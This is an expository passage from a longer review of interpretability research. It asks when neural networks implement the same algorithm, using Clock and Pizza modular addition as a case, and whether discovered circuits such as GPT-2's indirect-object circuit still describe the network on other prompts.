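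Requiring two networks to have the same parts is usually too strict a test of whether they implement the same algorithm. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that rotating, rescaling or reordering neurons changes how individual neurons behave but not the algorithm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s, all with perfect accuracy. It counted how many hidden units had to be patched to transfer this odd-or-even value from one run to another with a success rate above 90%. Ten networks required two units, nineteen required three and one required four. All 30 networks carry the same intermediate result even though their parts differ.

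The count can also change within one network during training. In one language model doing the name task, the number of attention heads needed for a 95% success rate went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

### Why no single standard suits every purpose

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

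Part of their case is that competent people disagree about when two computations are the same algorithm. One variant of Euclid's algorithm replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Starting from 21 and 8, it gets 3, because the nearest multiple of 8 to 21 is 24, and then 1, because the nearest multiple of 3 to 8 is 9. Every intermediate pair differs from those in the usual version, yet people call both Euclid's algorithm.

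Whether two computations count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a program P takes the output of a program Q as its input. We could run Q once and store its output, which is fast but may need a lot of memory. Or we could store almost nothing and rerun Q whenever P needs another character, which is slow. Blass and colleagues note that someone with strict limits on time or memory should treat these as different algorithms, while someone without such limits might regard the difference as an implementation detail.

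Small changes can also add up. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item as a pivot, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeating the process on each group. Some versions use the median of three items as the pivot. Using five items instead of three hardly seems to create a new algorithm, nor does any later small increase. But when the pivot is the median of the whole list, choosing the first one is almost as hard as sorting. If each version is the same algorithm as the next, the first must be the same as the last, which few people would accept.

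Describing everything at the lowest level doesn't avoid these problems, because it can hide differences that people might care about. For example, on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm can become the same program. A list of a network's multiplications and additions is low-level in the same way.

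The logician Yiannis Moschovakis was more optimistic. In *What Is an Algorithm?* (2001), he identified algorithms with systems of recursive equations, which define a function partly in terms of itself. Roughly, two systems are the same algorithm if their equations, once fully broken down, match one for one apart from names and order. By this definition, the two versions of Euclid's algorithm are different algorithms, because one uses division and the other subtraction. But the answer depends on which operations we take as basic, so the disagreement about detail becomes a disagreement about that choice.

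Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, also groups programs into algorithms by a precise relation, but he concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision. That seems right, but a claim that a network runs the same algorithm can still be definite if we state the standard for sameness.

Formal definitions of equivalence tend to require the same behavior across a wide range of situations. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007), for example, defines two algorithms as equivalent only if they behave the same way in all possible situations. A comparison on training inputs covers only some of those situations.

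### The Clock and the Pizza

The choice of standard has caused a dispute about small networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers a and b and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. If p is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two procedures in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. If k is 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock face. Other values of k arrange them differently.

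The Clock adds the two angles. It finds the coordinates of the new point from the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

which require the network to multiply values from a by values from b. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which needs no multiplication. The midpoint's direction is half the summed angle, or exactly opposite to it. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both come to 4, but the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it does by taking absolute values. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, combining absolute values also doubles the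 angle, and the score comes out as approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It is 1 when a and b are equal, and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite. With k = 1, a = 30 and b = 0, the factor is about 0.03. The correct answer, 30, still has the highest score, but its lead over 31 is about 1/38 of what it is when the network adds 15 and 15. Networks reduce this weakness by using several circles with different values of k, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

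Zhong and colleagues told the procedures apart by comparing a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it gave every position the same weight whatever the input. They used several tests:

- They measured how the output scores respond to small changes in the internal vectors for a and b. In a Pizza, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so changing either has the same effect. The responses were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the standard one.
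- They checked whether the correct answer's score depends on a − b, using a measure that is near 0 if the difference explains most of the variation and near 1 if it explains almost none. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.
- They removed all but one circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 33%, with no correct answers at certain values of a − b. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.
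- They fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's scores after isolating each circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

The constant-attention network therefore seemed to use the Pizza algorithm and the standard one the Clock algorithm. A formula's fit alone would be weak evidence, because the two formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores for both algorithms, and functions suited to either one explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. The tests based on a − b are more convincing, since they target the factor that distinguishes the formulas.

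Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. As attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some may have run a Pizza on one circle and a Clock on another. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the procedures the rest learned remain largely unexplained.

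### Two algorithms or one?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders when divided by suitable smaller numbers. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. So we can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the only number below 91 consistent with both results.

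This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but a circle can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on it. Another circle arranges the numbers differently and so narrows the answer down to a different group, and a few circles together leave only one number. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The evidence for this claim comes from networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. In most settings, replacing first-layer neurons with simple waves fitted to them did not reduce accuracy. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as the theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use circles that matched those factors. However, later layers of deeper transformers also needed terms that depend directly on a + b, like those the Clock produces.

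This is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues use "abstract algorithm" to mean a template that allows different implementations, and they accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could fit it. Their standard is stricter than requiring the same function but looser than requiring the same intermediate results. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which multiplying and taking absolute values are different procedures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives another fairly abstract description, in which trained two-layer networks take a majority vote among waves of different frequencies.

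When a network is damaged so that only one circle is left, the shared template gives some reason to expect errors, but only the finer description, the Pizza formula, predicts which pairs of numbers will cause them.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, which does conflict with the earlier findings. They argue that both kinds of network use equivalent internal representations, and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in a supposed Clock and a supposed Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the values for a single circle filled a flat disc, as expected for a Pizza, instead of lying on a circle's edge. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

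If this is right, the networks count as the same even when we compare their intermediate results, at least up to that layer. But a shared disc alone doesn't explain why one network treated a and b symmetrically and the other didn't. So the case that the networks share an abstract algorithm is stronger than the case that their intermediate steps are identical.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

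For modular addition, researchers had to work out each network's procedure before they could compare the procedures. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids most of this work. They use the term "interpretations" instead of "algorithms" because an interpretation is tied to a chosen level of detail, and they argue that defining sameness without one leads to absurd results. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

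Nobody can check every possible network, so the test uses a sample. For each of the two networks, researchers find components that play no part in the task and alter or remove some of them to create variants that should still run the original algorithm. The test then measures how well a linear map can convert one network's internal states into another's.

In each round, the test takes two variants of one network and checks whether the first variant is closer to the second or to the rival network. If both networks run the same algorithm, the two results should be about equally likely, and the final score, called congruity, is then near 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other than to the rival, congruity is 0.

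Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms, which decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four procedures that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting procedures. So the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

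They then compared language models on the name task. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models solve it one way and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. However, models in the same family also share much of their design and training data, which could itself make their internal states alike.

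In the last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's circuit for labelling parts of speech with its internal states when predicting the next word or symbol in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 across all predictions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and the punctuation that ends sentences, which depend largely on grammar. This suggests the two tasks may share an algorithm, but a score of 0.48 can't establish that, because the different sorting procedures averaged 0.43.

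To use the test, researchers still need to know which components don't matter for the task. Like the circuit tests, it covers only the inputs they choose.

### Judging an algorithm by how fast a network learns

Some algorithms differ only in their intermediate steps. For example, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) give the same answer for every x, but one doubles first and the other adds first. Testing a network's outputs on new inputs can't show which one it uses, however unusual the inputs are.

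Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes distinguishing algorithms that compute the same function, such as 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), by what a network implementing them would learn more easily next. Turning 2x + 2 into 4x + 2 takes one change, from 2 to 4, while 2(x + 1) needs two changes to become 4(x + 0.5). Learning 4x + 4 instead takes one change from 2(x + 1), to 4(x + 1), but two from 2x + 2. A network that learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4 is therefore more like 2x + 2. Morrison offers this as a definition of implementing an algorithm, so the network need not have parts that match the algorithm's steps.

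Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tested the idea on 100 small networks trained to compute 2x + 2 for x between −50 and 50. They then trained each network further on six pairs of new functions, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, and recorded which function in each pair it learned faster. They attributed an algorithm to a network if at least five of the six pairs favoured it. The method classified 13 networks as computing 2x + 2 and 54 as computing 2(x + 1), and left the other 33 unclassified. If the results had been random, it would have classified only about 22.

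Other methods didn't recover these groups. A network's accuracy was unrelated to its group, both on the original range and on values of x from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600. Similarities in the networks' activations and weights were also poor guides. A linear readout could recover both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer, so finding either value was not evidence that a network used the corresponding algorithm.

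In two further experiments, networks classified images using rules that put four shapes into two groups. Morrison and colleagues tested whether each network detected a group as a whole or each shape separately. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping faster than one with group detectors. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, they used the method to infer group detectors in 29 and separate detectors in 24. For three-dimensional scenes, the counts were 20 and 36.

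These results show that learning speed reveals a real difference between networks, but it is less clear that the networks differ in algorithm. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network that multiplies x by 2 and adds 2, so its parts plainly match 2x + 2. Under ordinary training, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. They then changed the learning rule to penalise differences between weights. Both weights were 2, and the new rule favoured changing them together, so the network learned 4x + 4 faster. By this test, its algorithm was now 2(x + 1), although its weights and activity before the extra training were exactly the same.

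Morrison accepts that an algorithm may depend on the learning rule. That may suit a theory of brains, which keep learning, but it fits poorly with questions about a fixed network's behaviour. Changing the learning rule makes no difference to how a network with frozen weights will handle a future input, because nobody will apply the rule.

### One network on two sets of inputs

Most of these standards compare two systems on the same inputs. When one network receives two separate sets of inputs, there are no shared inputs to compare. "Same function" can then only mean that a rule stated in advance gives the correct answers on both sets. Without a rule stated in advance, we could combine any two sets of answers into one function.

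The following calculation, which is not in Zhong and colleagues' paper, uses an idealised Pizza that gives equal weight to three circles, with k equal to 17, 3 and 44 as in the Pizza network described above. The familiar inputs are pairs of numbers 10 apart, and the new ones are pairs 26 apart. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0.93 on circle 17, 0.03 on circle 3 and 0.13 on circle 44 for the familiar pairs, and 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 for the new ones. Removing circle 17 would therefore cut the correct answer's score by about 85% on the familiar pairs and 3% on the new ones.

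The network gives correct sums and takes the same steps both times, but different parts do most of the computation. A different network might look up familiar sums in a memorised table and use the Clock for the rest, so only its function would stay the same. The hand-built network for comparing two pairs of numbers keeps the same steps and parts, but its function changes because some answers become wrong beyond the factor of 199.

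| Standard | Pizza, pairs 10 and 26 apart | Recall on familiar sums, Clock on new ones | Hand-built network, within and beyond a factor of 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function, as the task defines it | yes | yes | no |
| Same intermediate results in the same order | yes | no | yes |
| Same basic operations | yes | no | yes |
| Same parts doing most of the work | no | no | yes |

The table leaves out the amount of computation, the other half of strong equivalence, because a single pass through a fixed network takes the same amount of arithmetic for any input of a given length. The table also describes the hand-built network as running the ratio test. If it described the network as running the symbolic algorithm instead, the later steps would no longer match beyond the factor of 199. Some philosophers would also require the internal states to represent the same things on both sets of inputs.

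Which row matters depends on what we want to do. To predict the Pizza's answers on the new pairs, it is enough to know that the steps stay the same. But a safety monitor that tracked only circle 17, because most of the computation on familiar pairs happened there, would miss nearly all of the computation on the new ones.

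## Do circuits found on one set of prompts describe the network on others?

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts built from a few templates, then present it as the way the network does a task. The circuit may not match the network on prompts outside those templates. That could mean the network runs a different algorithm on them, or that the circuit or the test is flawed.

In most of the experiments below, the test prompts differ from those used to find the circuit, but they are plain English sentences or short sums that probably resemble many examples in the network's training data. A circuit that fails on such prompts is too narrow to describe even the network's in-distribution behaviour.

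### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied circuit performs the name task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the other one 99.3% of the time.

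Wang and colleagues proposed that the network follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Each step has its own kind of attention head. Duplicate token heads act at John's second mention, where they attend to the first mention and signal a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject", here John) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that later heads, called name movers, give to John. The name movers attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

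The whole circuit has 26 heads. Some provide a second way to detect the repeated name, and others make the right answer less likely. The backup name movers copy the name only when researchers ablate the regular name movers. An ablation can therefore bring in components that the intact network doesn't rely on for the task.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They left the MLP blocks in place, and the network fails at the task without the later ones, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

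### Repeating both names

If the network follows these three steps, it should have no name to output when a prompt repeats both names. For example, inserting the sentence "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the original prompt makes Mary and John each occur twice, so removing every repeated name eliminates both.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on 200 such prompts and on 200 with an added sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurred three times and John twice. If the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs most often, the model should output "John" on the prompts with the added sentence.

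Nainani and colleagues scored answers by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A difference of 3.48 makes Mary about 33 times as likely as John, and 1.23 makes her about 3.4 times as likely. The table shows the average for the full network, the original circuit, and new circuits they found on the new prompts. The numbers in brackets are faithfulness scores, which here are the circuit's logit difference divided by the network's.

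| Prompts | Full network | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The network still favoured the right name, though less strongly. The original circuit did better than the network it was supposed to describe, and on the last set of prompts its logit difference was more than two and a half times as large as the network's.

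Nainani and colleagues attributed the circuit's success to how it was tested. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit partly by position, including connections into the duplicate token heads only from John's second mention. On the new prompts, Mary's second mention should also produce a repeat signal, which is what makes these prompts hard. But the connections from that mention aren't in the circuit, so the knockout replaces the signal with an average. The S-inhibition heads then receive a repeat signal only for John, and the name movers output Mary. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the subject's second mention.

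The effect is visible in single heads. In the full network, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Three other S-inhibition heads attend more to "John" even in the full network, which helps explain why the network usually gets the right answer.

Most heads nevertheless kept their roles. In the isolated circuit, their attention to the relevant words typically changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections. The circuit for prompts that mention Mary twice needed 10 more connections, all from the second mention, and the circuit for prompts that mention her three times needed 20 more.

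Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its parts do generalise, but the three-step algorithm does not, at least if step 2 removes every repeated name. All three kinds of prompt would fit a looser version, in which the network suppresses each repeated name to some degree and outputs the name it suppresses least. But this version predicts little without a rule for how strongly the network suppresses each name. The strength may depend partly on the order of the names. The network did better when the right name came first in the prompt, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues left explaining the rest of the network's decision to later work.

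If a circuit stops matching the network on new prompts, there are three possible explanations. The network may have changed its mechanism. The circuit may always have been incomplete, but missing only parts that mattered little on the original prompts. Or the score may be misleading, because it depends on how the test treats everything outside the circuit. In the case of the two Marys, the heads stayed the same, but the circuit lacked some connections, and their absence made it appear to succeed under the knockout.

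### The worst cases among familiar prompts

An incomplete circuit may fail even on some prompts of the kind it was found on, and an average score can hide those failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. The first is the indirect-object circuit, the second predicts the next parameter in a description of a Python function, and the third completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

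Researchers tested each circuit by replacing the activity outside it with the network's activity on another sentence. They compared the circuit's predictions with the full network's using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement sentences, which gave a million pairs for each circuit.

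For the indirect-object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64, on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network's top prediction was "Tiffany". The circuit's top prediction was "them", and its third was "Daniel", a name from the replacement sentence.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active for romantic objects. There is another pattern in their ten worst pairs. In every one, the right answer is a typically female name and the replacement sentence contains only typically male names. Components outside the circuit may therefore carry information about gender, which the replacement sentence then contradicts.

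Some of the mismatch comes from the choice of replacement sentence. When the replacement had the same place and object as the original prompt, as in earlier tests of the circuit, the average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by arguing that the three-step algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. The test is a fair challenge to the claim that the circuit explains all of the network's output. But a conflicting object could change the probabilities of many words without affecting how the network chooses between the names.

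Even with matched replacements, which are a gentler test, the largest divergence between the circuit and the network was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In the worst cases, the circuit confidently repeated the subject or output a name from the replacement sentence, while the network answered correctly. This is good evidence that the circuit was incomplete from the start.

The year circuit matched the network much more closely. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction was the same as the network's. Those cases combined a late year, which leaves few valid answers, with a replacement sentence containing an early year, which allows almost any answer. We would expect a large divergence in such cases.

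uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples it takes to put a limit on rare failures. With about 1,050 independent samples, for example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. But the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. Their indirect-object prompts used just eight objects, so no number of samples would reveal how the circuit behaves with a ninth.

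### Testing circuits in both directions

The case of the two Marys covers one task in one small model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the name task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and recalling which item is in which box. They wrote several variants of each task, for example by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or by asking about the last box in a list instead of the first.

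They found a circuit for each variant, keeping the most important 5% of the network's connections, then tested it on other variants. A low score on another variant isn't enough to show a failure, because even a circuit found on that variant might score poorly there. So for circuits found on variants A and B, they calculated

shortfall on B = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B.

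A shortfall can also arise by chance from the choice of test prompts. To estimate how large a chance shortfall could be, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as that variant's noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the higher of the two variants' floors.

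In Llama, the circuit for recalling the first of eight items scored 52% on the last item, compared with 91% for the last item's own circuit. The last item's circuit scored 79% on the first item, compared with 97% for the first item's own circuit. The shortfalls of 39 and 18 points both exceed the floor of 12.2, so neither circuit transferred to the other item.

| Task | Transfer works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
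|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat only the seven failures in both directions as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms. A failure in one direction could simply mean that one variant requires everything the other does and more, so the larger circuit works on both variants while the smaller one works only on its own. If each circuit fails on the other's variant, neither can contain everything the other variant requires.

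The seven pairs include the change from names to letters, which failed in both directions in all three models. Even so, the circuits in these pairs shared many connections. Their overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with about 0.03 expected for two random sets of the same size and only 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same variant.

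That last figure also points to a weakness in the test. The noise floor accounts for chance in the test prompts but not in the search, which can return rather different circuits for the same variant. A network may also contain many circuits that reproduce its answers, so two searches could find different parts of one large mechanism. On GPT-2, a circuit found on the name task with John mentioned first scored 0.89 on prompts that repeat both names, while the circuit found on those prompts scored only 0.56. Both were scored on the same prompts, so the search that found the second circuit must have missed connections that matter.

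The test also measures only shortfall, so a circuit that exaggerates the network's behaviour passes. The original indirect-object circuit would count as a successful transfer to the prompts with three Marys, where it scored 2.59 and the new circuit scored 0.79. The 43 successes may therefore include circuits that describe the network badly.

Successful transfer doesn't show that the network uses a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition and box prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box prompts, and one found on the box prompts alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. The search had combined two mechanisms, which can't be detected from the mixed circuit's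 faithfulness scores.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, before searching for circuits. Their method largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit described the network on the other. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly differed in which variant they matched the network on. The method was less informative for the other pairs, where its groups often showed no more structure than random ones.

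### What a certified circuit guarantees

A search can return different circuits for similar prompts, so one response is to keep only the components that it selects reliably. *Certified Circuits* provides a guarantee based on this idea. For image classifiers, the method starts with a set of images of one class, such as crocodiles, and makes 1,000 smaller sets by dropping each image with probability 0.6. It then runs an ordinary circuit search on each smaller set. A component enters the certified circuit if more than 95% of the searches select it, after an allowance for sampling error. If more than 95% reject it, the method certifies that the component is outside the circuit. The method certifies nothing about the remaining components, but it leaves them out of the circuit too.

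To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose that someone swaps one image for another. About 60% of the smaller sets don't contain that image, so the searches on them return the same result as before. At most 40% of the votes can change, and a component with more than 95% support keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With two swaps, only 36% of the sets would contain neither image, and the majority could disappear. In general, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

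r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

where τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of dropping an image. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Larger sets of examples allow more images to be dropped, and the guarantee can then cover up to 59 changes.

The certificate guarantees that the method would return the same certified components despite changes in the set of examples used for the search. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit will match the network on a new image, since a search that makes the same mistake every time would also be certified.

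The other evidence for these circuits is their accuracy. The table gives results on ordinary ImageNet images and four shifted sets for ResNet-101, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
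| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuit used 34% of the network's components, while the ordinary circuit used 70%. Certified circuits were also smaller on every shifted set. When the researchers repeated the search on the shifted images, the certified method generally found circuits closer to the original ones than the ordinary method did, although results on ImageNet-O varied widely.

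These accuracies don't measure how well a circuit describes the network. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits classified 94% of the images correctly and the network 7%, so their outputs must have differed on at least 87% of the images. The test also ran each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score.

The components that the method leaves out raise a similar problem. For the class "digital watch", the certified components responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the omitted ones responded to hands and wrists. Leaving out the wrist detectors makes the circuit better at detecting watches, but if the network partly relies on wrists to recognise watches, the circuit describes the network less accurately, especially for a photograph of a bare wrist.

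On GPT-2 small, the circuits and the network differed less. On new prompts for the name task, the certified circuit was right every time and the network was right 98% of the time. On a harder version of the task, the circuit was right 91% of the time and the network 79%.

### Does a stable circuit predict good performance?

The certified method is meant to find components that stay the same when the examples change. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, instead treats the amount of change as information about the network. If a model learned a separate algorithm for each input length, it would fail beyond some length because its capacity is limited. A model that uses the same circuit at every length might do better on new lengths.

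Sun measures each connection's importance as the average change in performance when that connection is ablated, without drawing a sharp line between what is in a circuit and what is outside it. To compare two kinds of input, Sun ranks the connections by importance for each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about 79,000 connections by Sun's count, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, giving 64 combinations of lengths. Linking combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five groups. These included sums with a longer first number, sums with a longer second number and sums with numbers of equal length.

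Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model with a general procedure should handle 12 + 345,678 as well as 345,678 + 12. Gemma's circuits for the two orders fell into different groups, and Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first. For some pairs of lengths, reversing the order changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy tended to fall smoothly within a group and more sharply between groups.

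This is useful evidence that differences in circuits go along with differences in performance, but Sun describes the causal link only as a possibility. The groups also depend on the correlation threshold. At 0.4, all 64 combinations form one group, and close to 1, each is on its own. A network can also rely on different connections without changing its algorithm. The idealised Pizza network, for example, relied on different circles for different pairs of numbers but took the same steps each time.

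### Telling the explanations apart

To check whether the score is misleading, researchers can repeat the test with different replacements for the activity outside the circuit, such as average activity or activity from matched or unmatched sentences. If the circuit agrees with the network under one replacement but not another, neither result alone is strong evidence about the mechanism. Researchers can also compare the circuit with the network on each prompt and count exaggerated answers as errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average score near 1.

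Observing the intact network requires no knockout. Nainani and colleagues could tell that their circuit's success was artificial because the S-inhibition head divided its attention in the full network but not in the isolated circuit.

Restoring the right missing connections should improve an incomplete circuit. If the same connections also repair its worst failures on the original prompts, they were probably part of the mechanism all along. However, this check can miss connections that matter only on other prompts. For example, the original prompts contain no second "Mary", so no experiment on them could have shown that the connections for handling one were missing.

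Showing that the network changed its mechanism requires a further test. Suppose one group of components appears only in the circuit for names and another only in the circuit for letters. Researchers could knock out each group in turn and test the full network on both kinds of prompt. If each knockout damages performance on only one kind, the network relies on different parts for the two, as in the small networks that could either copy a token or recall a memorised answer. If a knockout does no damage, the result is harder to interpret, because backup heads may have taken over.

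Different parts can still carry out the same steps, so the last test is whether the circuits share an intermediate result. In the indirect-object circuit, this result is the signal that marks which name is repeated. Researchers could patch that signal from a prompt with names into a prompt with letters, choosing the two prompts so that the patched signal marks the other person as repeated. If the network's answer switches to match the patched signal, the network uses the same intermediate result for names and letters, even though the circuits differ. If the patch works only within each format, the network may still use the same result but store it differently.

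## Do networks switch to different rules on unfamiliar inputs?

When a circuit stops matching a language model on new prompts, researchers can't easily show that the model has changed its rule, partly because they don't know in advance which rules to look for. Li and colleagues avoided this problem with their parentheses task, in which two known rules give identical answers throughout training.

### Three rules for parentheses

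The strings have up to 40 parentheses. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has the same number of opening and closing parentheses. The nested rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The OOD test used strings with equal counts but improper nesting. The last column of the table shows a third rule, which depends only on the first symbol.

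| String | Kind | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | familiar | accept | accept | accept |
| `((()` | familiar | reject | reject | accept |
| `))()` | familiar | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(` | unfamiliar | accept | reject | accept |
| `))((` | unfamiliar | accept | reject | reject |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and up to about 153,000 parameters each. They varied the number of layers and attention heads, the random seeds, and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks weights and tends to remove unnecessary parts of the network. Every network correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds.

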